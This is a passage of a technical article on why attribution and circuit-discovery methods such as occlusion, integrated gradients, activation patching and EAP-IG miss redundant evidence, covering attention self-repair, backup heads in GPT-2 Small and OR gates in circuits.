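| A, B, background | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| A, background, B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
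| A, then B and background mixed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| A and B alternating, then background | 0.8 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The insertion score never penalises a map for leaving out B. If the network needs a whole object, the score penalises the map in the last row, which treats the two objects most equally, because restoring both at once takes twice as many pixels as restoring one.

The deletion score can also fail to show the problem. In the third row, the map gives B the same scores as the background, so a viewer would say it marks only A. If the network's output requires a whole object, this map has the same deletion score as the fair one, because losing a few random pixels of B brings the output to 0. Under the capped sum, the two maps have different deletion scores.

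The pointing game checks only whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside an annotated object of the right class. All four maps pass, because their brightest pixel lies on A or B. A stricter version places photographs of different classes in a grid and measures what fraction of the positive credit falls on the right one. As Rao and colleagues describe it, each class may appear only once in the grid, so this version never tests a map on two objects of the same class. Their own grid with a repeated class does include two photographs of the same class, but only one of them can affect the output.

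Another common score is the average drop, the percentage by which the network's confidence falls when it is given only the highlighted part of the photograph. On ImageNet, Chattopadhyay and colleagues report a drop of 46.6 percent for Grad-CAM and 36.8 percent for Grad-CAM++. If either of two dogs is enough to keep the confidence unchanged, a map that shows only one has a drop of zero, the best possible result. According to *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021), a map should ideally contain the minimum set of pixels relevant to the output, and by that standard a map of one dog is better than a map of both.

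Insertion and deletion scores together can reveal redundancy that neither shows alone. If a small region restores the full output but removing that region hardly lowers it, the rest of the photograph must also contain enough evidence. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes how researchers noticed this mismatch in some photographs while developing an attribution method, which led them to search for several sufficient sets instead of a single map.

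## Does the same failure occur inside language models?

A language model can also hold the same information in several places, either in different tokens (the words and word fragments that make up its input) or in internal components that do the same job. Researchers look for the parts behind an answer with the same methods they use for images, removing one part at a time or computing gradients, so they can miss redundant parts here too. In language models, some components also change what they do when another component stops working, which complicates the search.

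### Two tokens that carry the same information

An attention head copies information between tokens. It computes a score for each token and uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the tokens' values, which contain the information to be copied.

Suppose two tokens, A and B, each have a score of 8 and a value of 1, and 100 other tokens have a score of 0 and a value of 0. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the head's output is

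(2 × 2,981)/(2 × 2,981 + 100) = 0.984

Masking A removes it from the softmax, and the output becomes 2,981/(2,981 + 100) = 0.968. A had almost half the weight, but nearly all of it moves to B, which has the same value. Masking B has the same effect, so each token has an occlusion score of only 0.016, although masking both would reduce the output to 0.

If the two scores, a and b, differ, masking can single out one token. When both are high, the ratio of the two drops is about e²⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾, which grows even faster with the gap between the scores than the exponential rule for the sigmoid. The token with the higher score holds more weight, and masking it also leaves the weaker token behind. The table compares masking with the gradient and with IG, which here raises all scores together from 0.

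| Scores (a, b) | Masking: A, B | Gradient × score: A, B | IG: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 0.016, 0.016 | 0.065, 0.065 | 0.482, 0.482 |
| 8, 7 | 0.060, 0.0085 | 0.137, 0.044 | 0.627, 0.330 |

As with the two dogs, IG divides the credit more evenly.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this effect attention self-repair and show why the gradient vanishes. If sⱼ is the weight of token j, aⱼ is its score and gⱼ is the slope of the model's output z with respect to that weight, then

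∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Raising A's score takes weight from every other token. If another token is equally useful (gⱼ = gₖ), A's gain cancels that token's loss. In the example, only the 100 irrelevant tokens remain in the sum, with a combined weight of 0.0165. The gradient with respect to A's score is therefore 0.492 × 0.0165, or about 0.008, although the gradient with respect to A's weight is 1.

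To measure how common this is, Edin and colleagues examined the most important 1 percent of attention weights in several language models. They counted a case as self-repair if at least two tokens had weights above 0.01 and the slopes gⱼ of all such tokens were nearly equal. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and data set. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. The counts depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose mainly to get a manageable set of examples.

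### Activation patching and its gradient approximation

The usual counterpart of occlusion for internal components is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as three runs of the model. The first run uses a clean prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The second uses a corrupted prompt, for example with "Alice" in place of the second "John". The third repeats the clean prompt with one component's activation copied from the second run. The component's score is the resulting change in the output, often measured as a difference between the logits of two names.

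Testing thousands of components in this way takes thousands of runs. Attribution patching replaces the third run with an estimate:

score ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope of the output

According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the patching scores of all components. The estimate is gradient × input, with the corrupted activation as the baseline. Patching and its estimate can both give a score near zero to a component that has a backup, just as occlusion and gradients can with two redundant dogs.

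The gradient can also be zero because of how the output is measured. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which applies the estimate to the connections between components, warns against measuring the effect by the KL divergence, which measures how far the changed output probabilities are from the original ones. The KL divergence is 0 for the unchanged model and never negative, so the unchanged model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Using the difference between two logits avoids this problem but not saturation.

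*AtP* (2024) corrects two failures of attribution patching. When it patches the quantities that determine the attention scores, it recomputes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after it. It also randomly drops parts of the backward pass, because large positive and negative effects can otherwise cancel.

The first correction, recomputing the softmax, gives the correct drop when a single token saturates the attention. If only token A had a score of 8, setting that score to 0 would lower the output by 0.958, but the gradient estimate is 0.251. With two such tokens, the correction correctly gives a drop of only 0.016 for each. The redundancy still goes undetected because AtP\* is designed to approximate activation patching, which doesn't detect it either.

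### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known example of a backup comes from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, and found a circuit, a set of components that together perform the task. Three heads, called "name movers", copy the correct name to the output, and eight others can take over from them.

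Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this replacement in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the correct name's logit was 2.57 higher than the competing name's. Removing all three name movers reduced this lead only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs reduced the lead by another 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

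In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between the layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and named it the Hydra effect. Researchers later traced part of the effect to layer normalisation, which amplifies the remaining activity when removing a component reduces the total.

A backup head becomes more active when the name movers stop working, whereas the second dog in the capped sum supplies the same evidence whether or not the first dog is visible. While the name movers still work, the backup head may do so little that its fair share of the credit for the original output would also be small.

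Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a component that never matters, so no score based only on these quantities can tell the two apart. The team therefore measures each head's effect once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. For one primary component and one backup, this change equals the number from the earlier check with four versions of a photograph, apart from its sign.

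The table shows how well several methods separated the eight known backups from the other 133 heads, measured by the AUC.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing one head | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Integrated gradients for edges (EAP-IG) | 0.581 |
| AtP\* with dropout | 0.665 |
| Gradient after removing the name movers | 0.767 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

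IG did no better than the plain gradient here. One possible reason is that its path from the corrupted to the clean prompt keeps every component intact, so the backups may never become active. The last method had one advantage in this comparison, because the researchers specified which heads to remove first. When they removed other sets of three heads with a similar overall effect on the model, the method's AUC fell to 0.40.

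The method was also somewhat useful outside this circuit. In eight other models, adding the heads it selected to an incomplete circuit helped more than adding random heads. But in three of the eight, the simpler choice of adding the next heads of the same kind worked at least as well. Across twelve tests with several kinds of circuit, the average rank correlation between the growth in effect and an independent measure of repair was only about 0.12.

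Scores for single components can also mislead when researchers use them to judge a whole set. In an example from *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), the heads outside a circuit were helpful while the circuit was intact but harmful after it was removed. Removing those heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 in the first case and raised it by 1.08 in the second.

### Compensation without a duplicate

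*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much apparent self-repair does not require any component to switch on. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They changed the activity of these core neurons in steps rather than simply deleting them. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activity, −1 is its activity for the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint between the two.

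They then measured how much other units contributed to the correct answer at each dose λ. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own effect + γ × λ

Of 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call such units counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two further doses fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect prediction). In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads testable on the name task followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

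This matters for attribution because a counterweight can make removing a component look unimportant even without saturation. Suppose a core neuron adds 1 to the output and a counterweight subtracts 0.4 in response. Removing the core neuron also removes the counterweight's response, so the output falls by 0.6 instead of 1. The system is linear, so the gradient, patching and IG all give the core neuron 0.6. This is the neuron's correct total effect, and no second component could have produced the answer alone.

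A small drop after a removal therefore does not establish redundancy. The straight line held only for doses between −1 and 1, and the tests on the four larger models covered a single task with a one-word answer. Gong and colleagues also found a gradual response in GPT-2, where the backup heads contributed more with each name mover removed. But the backup heads already contributed positively in the intact model, so a negative slope does not necessarily mean that a component initially opposes the answer.

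### AND, OR and additive connections

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for redundancy in the connections, or edges, of a circuit. It distinguishes three ways a component can combine the signals from two others. An AND gate needs both signals, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate adds them up. In the paper's small test network, the OR gate is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of the two signals. This is the same function as the capped sum.

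Patching can run in two directions. Noising starts with the clean prompt and replaces one signal with its corrupted version. Denoising starts with the corrupted prompt and restores one clean signal. If both signals are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the effects are:

| Gate | Function | Noising one signal | Denoising one signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 |
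| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 |

Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they tend to miss OR edges. Attribution patching scores each edge while all the others remain in place, so it gives both edges of the OR gate a score of zero. ACDC tests the edges in turn and permanently discards unimportant ones, so it keeps exactly one of the two. It discards the first edge because the second is still there, and must then keep the second. The order of the search alone determines which of the two equal connections appears in the circuit.

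Methods that learn which edges to keep can also keep only one edge of an OR gate, because a second would make the circuit larger without making its output more accurate. Which edge they keep depends on the random starting values.

Chen and colleagues therefore run each method in both directions and combine the effects. For a gate with two signals, half the sum of the noising and denoising effects equals the Shapley value, which is ½ for each signal of an OR gate. The noising effect minus the denoising effect identifies the gate, since it is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER, the same values as in the check with four photographs.

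They tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 Small. Removing the combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. The results were also more consistent between runs. For name-task circuits with 1,000 edges, two runs differed on average by about 22 fewer edges with ACDC and about 90 fewer with a method that uses a learned mask. The edges of an OR gate usually came from heads with the same function, which fits the idea of backups.

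The classification is less exact in a real model than in the small network. Chen and colleagues label an edge as OR if it appears in the denoising circuit but not in the noising circuit, so the label depends on how many edges each circuit may contain. They made the two circuits the same size because larger differences in size led to more errors. For ACDC and the learned mask, the combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the noising circuits did. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same three gates to study how circuits change during further training.

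### Scoring edges with integrated gradients

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, is a method that Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024. It averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean activations instead of using a single point. For an edge from component u to component v, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, write the score as

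(x_u − x′_u) × average of ∂L/∂x_v over k points

where x_u and x′_u are the clean and corrupted activations of u, and L is the measure of the output. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) uses five points, following a recommendation by Hanna and colleagues.

Five points on the path can be enough, as in the attention example with two scores of 8, where they give each token 0.477, close to the exact IG value of 0.482. The combined version of attribution patching by Chen and colleagues uses only the two ends of the path and gives 0.071, because the softmax is nearly flat at both ends. The combined method works much better with actual patching. For scores of 0 and 8, the noising and denoising effects are 0.016 and 0.948, and their average is 0.482.

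Zhang and colleagues found this kind of flatness in GPT-2. For one edge on the name task, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. Three of the five sampling points are inside or at the edge of these stretches. An exact integral would still be correct, since flat stretches add nothing to it, but an estimate from only five points may be coarse.

Their method, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line with a path that moves at each step in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output on the corrupted prompt. On six tasks with three sizes of GPT-2, the resulting circuits reproduced the model up to 17.7 percent better. However, EAP-GP averages the gradients along the curved path and multiplies that average by the total change in activation, rather than multiplying each gradient by the change at its step. The scores therefore don't generally satisfy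 completeness.

Edin and colleagues change the backward pass instead of the path. Their method, GIM, makes three corrections:

- It computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which makes the attention weights more equal.
- It treats the scaling factor of layer normalisation as fixed, so that other components cannot appear to compensate.
- Where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, it halves the gradient to avoid counting the input twice.

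At a temperature of 2, the two tokens in the attention example each have a weight of 0.26 instead of 0.49, and the other 100 together have 0.48. The gradient no longer vanishes. If we include the usual division by the temperature, gradient × score rises from 0.065 to 0.50 for each token, close to an even split. This is partly luck, since a temperature of 3 would give 0.23. Edin and colleagues chose 2 based on experiments with one model on two data sets.

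GIM was tested on a public benchmark with GPT-2 and three newer models, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. One of the benchmark's measures is how much of a model's performance is retained by circuits of various sizes. On this measure, GIM scored 2.13 on average, compared with 1.56 for the better version of EAP-IG, 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching and 0.27 for random scores. On a second measure, which ignores whether a score is positive or negative, GIM and EAP-IG were about equal. GIM's advantage may come mainly from separating helpful components from harmful ones.

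The softmax correction also seems to account for only a small part of the gain. Edin and colleagues ran a related test on input tokens, which measured how much the prediction suffers without the tokens with the highest attribution scores, and repeated it with each correction removed in turn. For Llama-3.2 1B on a question-answering data set, the full method scored 0.69. It scored 0.68 without the softmax correction, but 0.45 without the correction for multiplication and 0.36 without the one for layer normalisation.

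Attention self-repair follows from the softmax, so it can occur in any current model that uses softmax attention. How often it occurs in the largest models is harder to predict, because Edin and colleagues looked for it only in models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters. The evidence for OR gates and for EAP-GP comes only from GPT-2 models.

The corrupted prompt also affects the result, much as the baseline does for images. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a corrupted prompt by comparing gradients across paraphrases of the same prompt. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, another small model, this method performed about as well as or better than edge attribution patching and its variants. But it uses only gradients from the intact model, so it should still give low scores to components whose gradients have vanished through saturation.

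Missing a redundant connection could matter most when researchers use the scores to change a model. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) finds the connections that supply a fact before editing them, and uses EAP-IG to do so partly because ordinary gradients saturate. If two connections can each supply the old fact and the scores identify only one, the edited model may still give the old answer.
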